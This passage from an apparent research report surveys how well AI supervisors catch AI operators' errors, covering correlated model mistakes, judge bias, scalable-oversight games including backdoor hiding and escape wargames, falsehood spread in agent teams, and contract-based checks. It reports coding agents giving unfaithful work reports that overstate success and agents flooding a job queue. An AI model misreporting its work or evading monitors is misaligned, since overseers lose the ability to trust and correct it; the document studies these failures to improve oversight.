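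Adding more judges helped little. Kohli calculates that the nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges. On the 319 pairs where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on the pairs where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the nine models provided less information than three independent judges would.

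Hard cases don't seem to explain most of the overlap either. Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them and worked out how accurate a panel of independent models would have been. Difficulty accounted for at most about a third of the real panel's shortfall. This estimate may understate the role of difficulty, since models can struggle with sentences that people find easy.

Using a supervisor from another company can reduce shared mistakes, but estimates of the benefit vary. In Kohli's test, k averaged 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones, though the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges to check product labels for online shops, found a larger difference, with 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families. Its judges seem to include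 the same model with different prompts, which would raise the same-family figure. If operator and supervisor each erred on 20% of cases, choosing a supervisor from a different family would raise the catch rate from 38% to 53% on *SynthAVE*'s figures, while choosing one from a different developer would raise it from 45% to 49% on Kohli's.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, which implies a k of about 0.2. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Some prompts can make the problem worse: when Kohli had the judges reason step by step, the average correlation rose to 0.46.

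In these tests, models did the same job side by side, whereas a supervisor reads finished work. The tests also count two models as failing together even if they choose different wrong answers. A supervisor that works out its own answer would notice such a disagreement, although it couldn't supply the right answer. It is more likely to miss the error when both models arrive at the same wrong answer.

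*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. The researchers used the published answers of 71 models to one set of multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second. Random guessing among the wrong options would have produced 33% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more, but some unrelated models gave nearly identical wrong answers. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, and the researchers know of no public connection between them.

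Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when one model's answers were used as the answer key for grading others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct wherever it had made the same ones. The overrating was often especially large for models from the same company. The grading model also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

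### Judges that favour similar models

Agreement alone is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore propose a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

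On yes-or-no questions, for example, two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of the answers, both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, which is also the value of k in this case. With more than two options, the measure counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability a model gives to each option, so two nearly undecided models don't count as opposites when one slightly favours yes and the other no.

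The researchers took 8,707 difficult questions that made sense with or without a list of options. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to nine judges. The judges then marked the models' free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The largest Qwen2.5 judge rated 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen2.5 model as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, Llama had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

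The judges might have given similar models higher marks because those models were better, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and marks fell from an average of 0.84 to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained significant for all nine judges. This doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks. To test that, the researchers would need to make a model less similar to its judge without changing its ability, which they don't know how to do.

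They also compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same trend in their data. If it continues, better models will make fewer errors, but a supervisor will catch a smaller share of them. Suppose both models' error rates fall from 20% to 10% while k rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The share of cases where both fail then drops from 8.8% to 5.5%, but the share of the operator's errors that the supervisor misses rises from 44% to 55%.

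### Identical agents make identical choices

In the experiments that Anthropic reported in August 2026, copies of one model also behaved alike when there was no correct answer. Of 30 game-building agents, 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. Agents in a writing workshop repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, over half built either a program that simulates light to draw images or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures, even though they could communicate.

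Some choices that agents share cause harm, although a shared title does not. In a repeated game where agents could cooperate or betray one another, they all settled on the same strategy and did worse because they betrayed one another at the same time. In another experiment, agents that had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity flooded it with automatic requests, some repeating 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A supervisor running on the same model, with the same view of the queue, might well have recommended the same tactic.

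These are anecdotes from agents that started with nearly identical prompts, so they can't provide a value for k. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

### What a second copy can add

The main reason to think that a second copy of the same model can help is that a supervisor starts from a different prompt than its operator. *VeriHarness* (2026), a study of agents that verify long tasks, explains that a verifier can compare several attempts at the task and investigate where they differ. It can also check one claim at a time by looking up a source or redoing a calculation. The operator has the same tools but may never have had a reason to question that claim. Finally, a verifier can work from a list of checks based on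 past failures, including requirements that every attempt overlooked. On this account, k depends on what the two agents see and do as well as on their model, and a designer can lower it.

Separate information helps only if the agents use it. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that together pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, but groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%. The agents either didn't mention the facts that only they had or didn't press them once the others agreed. A supervisor with the decisive fact could fail in the same way if it gave too much weight to its operator's confidence.

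*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested open models as verifiers on nine kinds of problem. The models judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. The gain from verification is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. If a model solves 60% of the problems and 75% of the answers its verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger within a family, and largest across families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions were more similar to their own.

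Shared mistakes may not explain all of this gap, because the results for other families average over all their models, including weak ones whose errors may be easy to find. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which covers questions about medical images, describes a stricter comparison. It includes only wrong answers and adjusts for how lenient each verifier is and how readily verifiers accept each model's errors.

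Another reason strong models gain little from checking themselves, Lu and colleagues suggest, is that they have already done so. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The mistakes left in a Qwen3 answer are therefore usually ones that the same model has already missed in one check.

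Verification also helped more with Sudoku and mathematics than with factual questions. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, so a model can recognise a bad solution even if it couldn't have found a good one. To check a date or a scientific fact from memory, the verifier needs the same knowledge that the operator needed to answer correctly, and a copy of the operator has the same gaps.

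### The self-correction blind spot

A second copy might also benefit from reading the work as someone else's. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by planting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. In a very simple case, the error was the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model corrected it in the user's message but not in its own answer.

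The "self-correction blind spot" is the percentage by which a model's correction rate falls when an error appears to be its own. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Because the errors were identical, the models evidently knew enough to correct many of those they left uncorrected.

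Tsui then shifted the internal activity of two small models towards the pattern produced by errors in a user's message, and the models corrected more of the errors in their own answers. This is good evidence that the apparent source of a text affects how a model treats it, although in this design a text's source always changes along with its position in the conversation. Tsui suggests that systems with several agents may partly overcome the blind spot, because each agent receives the others' work as outside input.

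The advantage looks much smaller for mistakes that models make naturally. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. In the earlier break-even example, the supervisor had to get 20% of the operator's errors corrected. A supervisor told to look for faults, or given new evidence, might do better than a model that simply receives the text. But on these figures, changing the apparent author would not by itself justify using a second copy that rejects as much sound work as the supervisor in that example.

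The blind spot is also largely a problem of older models. Tsui links it to training examples that rarely show someone making a mistake and correcting it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, and models trained to reason at length had little or none. A company that runs its agents on reasoning models will therefore gain less from having a second copy read the work. The blind spot does not explain Cash's leniency either, because Cash already received Claudius's proposals as messages from another agent.

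### Supervising a more capable operator

Choosing a less capable supervisor because it thinks differently from the operator can lead to more errors, since independence doesn't always make up for lost ability. To illustrate this with the formula, suppose the operator errs on 20% of cases. One supervisor also errs on 20%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the operator's. A second supervisor errs on 35%, with a correlation of only 0.2. The second supervisor catches more of the operator's errors (46% compared with 32%), but it also rejects more of the sound work (30% compared with 8%). With the same repair rates as before, 18.7% of cases end in error under the second supervisor and 16.5% under the first.

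Weak supervisors may also be worse at catching errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests models on open-ended mathematics, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged their own and each other's solutions. All three found errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest verifier, and Claude couldn't identify the errors in the stronger models' work. Gemini missed errors most often in its own solutions, which is consistent with shared mistakes, but GPT-5 also missed errors most often in Gemini's solutions. Some errors therefore seem to be hard to find whichever model is checking. This may partly explain why Liu's weak model didn't solve more coding problems when a second weak model supervised it.

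A weaker model can still know things that a stronger one doesn't. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers and found that the stronger models improved most when the two had made different mistakes before training. Training on many answers is different from reviewing a single piece of work, but the result is a reason to look for a supervisor whose knowledge complements the agent's, not just any different model.

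Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the gap in ability through games between an overseer, called the Guard, and an opponent that tries to defeat oversight, called Houdini. They rated each model in both roles with the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two players' ratings matters:

Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

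A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. To relate skill in a game to general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They modeled skill as flat until an AI is capable enough to play, then rising in a straight line, then leveling off when more ability no longer helps.

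They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating were 400 points above the overseer's:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find and vote out one secret killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must detect a fault deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
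| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge picking a side at random would be right half the time. The estimates also help the weak overseer by letting it check a slightly stronger model, which checks a stronger one, and so on up to the opponent. Every step has to succeed, so the chances of success at each step are multiplied together, and the researchers chose the number of steps that gave the best result.

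These success rates are estimates and were not observed in play. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents won little more than half their games against the weakest overseers, so the overseers did far better than the estimated 10%. The 10% figure presumably describes opponents beyond the range of the models tested, and it assumes that the fitted lines continue in the same direction.

The slopes of those lines may be more informative than the percentages. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability improved a model more as an overseer than as an opponent. Backdoor Code showed the reverse because stronger opponents were more likely to write a fault that worked and still passed the program's tests. Reviewers detected such faults about as often whichever model had written them.

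Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simpler than real oversight. In Wargames, both sides only described their plans, and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided what happened. Gemini introduced the same invented scientist in 12% of the stories, so the scenarios were probably less varied than one would expect from the number of games. Chatbot Arena ratings also measure which answers people prefer, which may depend on style.

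Supervision should usually be easier in a workplace than in these games. An operator that quotes the wrong price by mistake hasn't chosen that error to get past its supervisor. A company can also let its supervisor see payments, stock records and test results, whereas the villagers and the debate judge have only what other players tell them. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many ordinary mistakes a weaker supervisor would miss. They are more relevant when the operator could gain by hiding what it did. For example, a shopkeeper told to maximise profit might hide that it had withheld a promised refund.

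## How errors spread and which checks stop them

A supervisor that misses an operator's error can also spread it. Suppose an operator reads an old notice and wrongly reports that the company has moved its customer records to a new database. The supervisor believes the report and writes a plan in which three operators take their figures from that database. The operator that made the mistake now has an instruction that seems to confirm its report. The other two receive the instruction without the notice, so they can't see how old the claim is. If the supervisor later compares the three sets of figures, they may well agree, because they all come from the wrong database.

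In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case on teams of agents built with six common software frameworks. They gave one agent an outdated notice about moving a data source and counted how many of the other agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, the error spread to the whole team, even where some agents were assigned to review the work.

How far a falsehood spread depended heavily on where it began. CrewAI and LangGraph, two of the frameworks, put a supervisor at the centre of the team. In both, the infection rate was 100% when the falsehood began with the supervisor, but 16% in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph when it began with an operator. The supervisors may have recognised some of the operators' claims as false, or they may not have needed them.

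The researchers measured this spread by putting the notice in the agent's own instructions. Models tend to trust those instructions, so ordinary mistakes may spread less. In a separate test, the researchers sent a false claim as a message. When the message stated the claim plainly, it rarely reached the finished work, though in one setting it did so in 47% of runs. Presenting the claim as company policy raised the rate to at least 85% in every framework except CrewAI. A supervisor's instructions carry similar authority, which may be why operators accepted its errors so readily.

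### A contagion model

Xie and colleagues model the falsehood as an infection. Let s be the chance that an agent currently relies on it. In each round, an agent that holds the falsehood passes it to a reader of its messages with probability p, and drops it with probability q. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the chances for the agents whose messages it reads, then:

new s = (1 − q) s + (1 − s) [1 − (1 − p s₁)(1 − p s₂) …]

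The square brackets contain the chance that at least one message persuades the agent. For teams with a central supervisor, the researchers' best fit was p = 0.67 and q = 0. A falsehood that starts with the supervisor then has a 67% chance of reaching any given operator after one round and an 89% chance after two. One that starts with an operator has to pass through the supervisor, so it has a 45% chance of reaching another operator after two rounds. The supervisor is also more likely to accept a claim it hears from two operators, doing so 89% of the time, even if both took it from the same notice.

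A small error grows at first if p × ρ is greater than q. Here ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix showing which agents read which, and it measures how densely they are connected. For a supervisor exchanging messages with n operators, ρ is √n. With four operators and p = 0.67, p × ρ is 1.34, and q can't exceed 1. In this model, then, correcting agents after they have accepted the falsehood can't prevent its early growth, so a check has to lower p by stopping the message before it reaches the next agent.

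The model fits the growth curves well but doesn't explain why falsehoods from supervisors and operators spread differently. If q were zero, a falsehood from an operator would also eventually spread to the whole team, but in the experiment it usually didn't. The model uses the same p for a supervisor reading a report and an operator reading an order. The researchers describe the growth condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction.

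### Blocking a false claim

One proposed remedy is software that reads each message before delivery and splits it into single claims. The software compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed. A claim that follows from the record goes through, and a claim that contradicts it goes back to the sender with the evidence. Everything else counts as uncertain. The least strict policy forwards uncertain claims with a warning label. The balanced policy looks up those from supervisors and other central agents, and the strict policy looks up all of them.

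Averaged over three frameworks and three ways of presenting the falsehood, these policies kept it out of the finished work in 89%, 93% and 94% of runs. Asking agents to review their own messages kept it out in 32%. The balanced policy used about 31,000 tokens per usable result and the strict one about 58,000, so checking the central agents brought most of the benefit with roughly half the tokens.

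Results for LangGraph, one of the frameworks with a supervisor, were weaker than the averages. When the false claim was presented as an urgent security fix, all three policies stopped it in only 77% of runs. When it was presented as company policy, the cheapest policy stopped it in 58%. The lookups relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built and on GPT-4o mini's judgement. A company whose records don't cover the disputed claim would probably do worse.

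With detection on but blocking switched off, the falsehood stayed out of the finished work in 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% without any defence, and the system used nearly five times as many tokens. The Leiden researchers argued that a manager's authority needs verification behind it, and this experiment adds that verification achieved almost nothing without the authority to stop a message.

### Late checks and where to put them

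A late check leaves more work to undo. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second step of a task, the team had produced one round of work based on the error. By the sixth step, it had produced 3.9 rounds. The wasted work matters, but this measure counts what the team produced before the correction, so it almost has to rise with delay and doesn't show that agents resisted being corrected.

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*, argues that a late check can also create errors, even if the checker knows the truth. In his model, agents estimate a number and a checker pushes their estimates towards the right answer, but it works from old estimates. In the simplest case:

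next error = current error − g × (error D rounds ago)

The error dies out only if the strength of the correction, g, is below 2 sin(π / (4D + 2)), where D is the delay in rounds. This limit is 2 for an immediate check, 0.62 for a delay of two rounds and 0.28 for a delay of five.

For example, suppose an estimate is 10 too high and g is 0.5. An immediate check halves the error each round. With a delay of five rounds, the checker keeps subtracting 5 each round because its corrections are still based on the original error. The estimate is right after two rounds but 20 too low after six, and the later swings get larger.

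Itkin reproduced such swings with six open models on eight numerical questions. With a delay of five rounds, the estimates overshot the true value in both directions in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 4% without a delay. But his software calculated each correction, and he instructed the agents in the prompt to follow it. The experiment therefore shows that agents can carry out a bad correction rule, but it didn't test whether a real reviewer would apply one.

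Itkin's test with factual questions was closer to ordinary review. Three agents answered 400 questions while four others kept repeating wrong answers. A model checked the three agents' answers against reference material, either immediately or five rounds late. On one set of questions, the three agents were right about 60% of the time with the immediate check and 61% with the late one. On the other set, the figures were 78% and 79%. These differences could be chance, and Itkin treats the experiment as inconclusive about whether delay makes answers unstable. Correcting an error early still makes sense because other agents may build on it, but there is little evidence that correcting it late makes answers unstable.

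Itkin also proposes placing a limited number of checkers one at a time, each where it most reduces a mathematical measure of the network's error. In a simulated network of 15 agents with eight checkers, this rule lowered the measure from 9.1 to 2.3, compared with 2.5 for random placement and 2.9 for choosing the agents with the most connections. Itkin has not tested the rule with language models, and his theory assumes that connected agents influence each other equally, which is not true of a supervisor and an operator.

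The balanced policy in *From Spark to Fire* is therefore better evidence about where to place checks, and it supports checking what the supervisor sends out. For the same reason, a plan should be checked before operators act on it. *VReAct* (2026) reports that adding a planning step without its matching check made a small model's results worse, though the pilot covered only five questions.

### What a supervisor can learn from reports

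Many supervisors see little besides the operator's report. In the newsroom trial, Seymour Cash learned of the forged board papers from Claudius and had no other source. Even without forgeries, reports are often unreliable. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports with the records of the work and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or that the records didn't support.

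They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and 69% of these overstated success. One agent added code to create some missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist when other programs needed them, but the code was discarding every command. The user discovered this only by restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

Anthropic tested how well a model can judge reports when it can't check the facts itself. In each run, a listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using only information from four scripted scouts. The scouts gave partial, overlapping reports, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable. As the rate of lying rose, Mythos 5's decision accuracy held near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy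 fell to about 0.62.

A capable model can detect a false report without seeing the facts if other reports contradict it, so a supervisor could give several operators overlapping work. Software could do some of the checking too, since one of Anthropic's comparison policies ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. But a supervisor with one operator has no second report to compare, and a coordinator that divides a task to avoid duplicated work removes the overlap.

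The honest scouts were also always right. In the database example, all three operators would repeat the same false claim, and models tend to share mistakes even when they work separately. Agreement among the operators is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the scouts.

The listener couldn't ask for a record, send a report back or question the scout. A supervisor with those powers might do better than these figures suggest, but a supervisor might also do worse against an operator that chose when to lie. Agents already tend to neglect a decisive fact that only one of them knows, as in Anthropic's hiring experiment, and telling the supervisor to be more suspicious would presumably make this worse.

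### Original records and tests that run

The best-supported remedy is to let the checker inspect the work itself. In *OpenComputer* (2026), people judged 120 tasks that agents had carried out in ordinary software. Programs that inspected the software's final state matched their verdicts on 113 tasks, while a model that read the agent's record and looked at screenshots matched them on 95. Both used the same checklist, but the model often saw only part of a window and had to guess the rest. The programs also applied fixed rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better access.

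Records are more useful when the checking model is told what to look for. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the work, guided by a list of common kinds of false claim. It scored 93% on a measure that counts both missed faults and false alarms. The same model scored about 80% with the same records but only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. The gain therefore came from the method, and the test doesn't show how much the records contributed.

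A supervisor doesn't have to read all this material. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), the manager can't open files or applications. Separate auditors check the computer after each round and record what they find. The manager plans the next step from their findings, so it doesn't rely only on the operator's account.

Running a test is a stronger check than a model's judgement, because the result doesn't depend on how convincing the work looks. The verifier in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) extracts claims from finished work, turns them into procedures and runs them. On 445 records of command-line tasks, it was more accurate than the best checker that relied on a model's judgement. In one case, it produced a working counterexample showing that a program broke a condition stated in the task. The benchmark had rewarded that program because its tests didn't cover the condition.

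A model's opinion can still help when a designer uses it to choose between options. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) had a model compare possible actions at each step of a customer-service task. The success rate rose from 48.7% with one option per step to 55.7% with nine. This method avoids one harm a supervisor can do, which is sending sound work back for revision, but generating eight extra options per step takes more compute.

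In *Lean4Agent* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged agent workflows from their descriptions. Its verdicts corresponded only weakly to how the workflows performed on software tasks. For tasks that involved understanding research papers, the verdicts agreed more closely with a formal check.

### Maat: a contract in place of a judge

Companies can also write rules for what agents may do and have software enforce them. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes one such system, developed by Elina's company, SynWe. Maat checks the data that one agent hands to the next against a contract, without using a language model. The contract lists required fields, approved people and suppliers, price and payment limits, tax rules, and where the company may process data. Maat also tracks values that should stay the same throughout, such as a patient's identity.

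In one demonstration, a pricing agent applied a 40% discount when the contract allowed 10%. The arithmetic was correct, so the next agent would have issued the invoice if Maat had not blocked the handoff. In other simulated cases, Maat stopped an insurance payment of €1,310 that should have been €810 and detected that the same product had a different price in each of three online marketplaces.

Elina tested Maat on six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and planted errors in their data. Maat could block handoffs in 174 runs, and it stopped 94 of them. Elina reviewed every stop by hand. Maat had caught the planted error in 45 cases and a real, unplanted error in 13. In one other case, it had rightly stopped because an agent couldn't determine a payment. The remaining 35 stops (37%) were false alarms.

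| Workflow | Runs stopped | False alarms | Score change without unjustified stops | Score change counting them as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales | 20 of 25 | 8 | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 22 of 25 | 17 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | 7 of 25 | 3 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Process discovery | 5 of 30 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| Online retail | 18 of 45 | 1 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
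| Health insurance | 22 of 24 | 6 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

The changes compare runs with and without Maat. For the two score columns, an automatic rule decided which stops were unjustified, so its counts differ slightly from the manual review's. Even the favourable column calls for caution, because a run that Maat stopped for a good reason gets full marks despite delivering no finished work. That is fair when the stop prevents a wrongful payment, since stopping is most of the benefit, but less fair when someone still has to complete the task.

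The first version of the study reported gains in all six workflows. An audit after publication found that the scoring had often counted any early stop as a success, and Elina withdrew the claim. The interception rate from Isotopes AI has a similar weakness.

Most of the false alarms came from faults in Maat itself. In 22 cases, it carried over a count of failures from earlier runs and switched to its strictest setting, then failed to recognise the sources that agents had given for their data. In eight cases, it treated a legitimately empty answer, such as a patient with no allergies, as missing information. In four, it rejected a correct refusal to pay an insurance claim because the contract expected a payment. Elina has since corrected these faults and replayed the saved runs, but has not reported any new live runs.

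A fixed rule that is wrong fails the same way every time, so an engineer can find and repair the fault. A model's judgement is harder to correct because it may vary from case to case. Someone still has to notice that the rule is wrong, and Elina recommends that companies start by logging what Maat would have blocked.

Elina doesn't report what share of the planted errors that reached a handoff got past Maat. The agents corrected some planted errors before handing over their work. The checks meant to catch them missed at least two kinds, an inflated usage figure and a changed patient identity.

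Maat will let through an error that breaks no rule, such as a false explanation for a decision that stays within every limit. A company can also foresee an error but misjudge its importance. When one retail agent repeatedly counted the same revenue twice, Maat logged a warning but let the work continue because the rule wasn't set to block.

Maat added almost nothing in software development, even on the favourable measure. Elina attributes this to the agents' habit of returning to the original specification, which let them correct their own errors. Rules seem most useful where later agents can't easily recover the original facts and the permitted values are known in advance. The forced price lookups in Project Vend suited a shop for similar reasons.

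### Another model family or a person

Choosing a supervisor from another model family is easy because no one has to write a contract, but the evidence for it is weaker. In the previous section's examples, it raised the catch rate by 4 to 15 percentage points. The new supervisor may still see only the operator's report.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested chains of agents that ran on models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. Each agent read the earlier answers and wrote its own. In chains of three, a score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, so errors don't always grow as they pass between agents. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The later agents apparently removed many doubtful claims and lost some correct information. Testing whether mixing model families helped would require comparing these chains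 with chains of three copies of one model.

A person can bring knowledge that none of the agents has. An Anthropic employee recognised that the onion contract was illegal, and a call to a real director would have exposed the newsroom's forged papers. The evidence for escalating to a person is mostly cases like these. Anthropic's test of command approvals also showed that people are poor at checking a constant stream of requests.

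Escalation to a person therefore works better when it is limited to a few important decisions, with the relevant record attached. More than a third of Maat's stops were false alarms, so if it had sent them all to a person, a busy reviewer could have learned to approve them without looking. The reviewer also needs to know what the software has checked. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) points out that software that coordinates agents confirms that an agent followed the procedure and declared the job finished, but not that the result is correct. A reviewer who takes "completed" to mean "checked" may approve work that nobody has examined.
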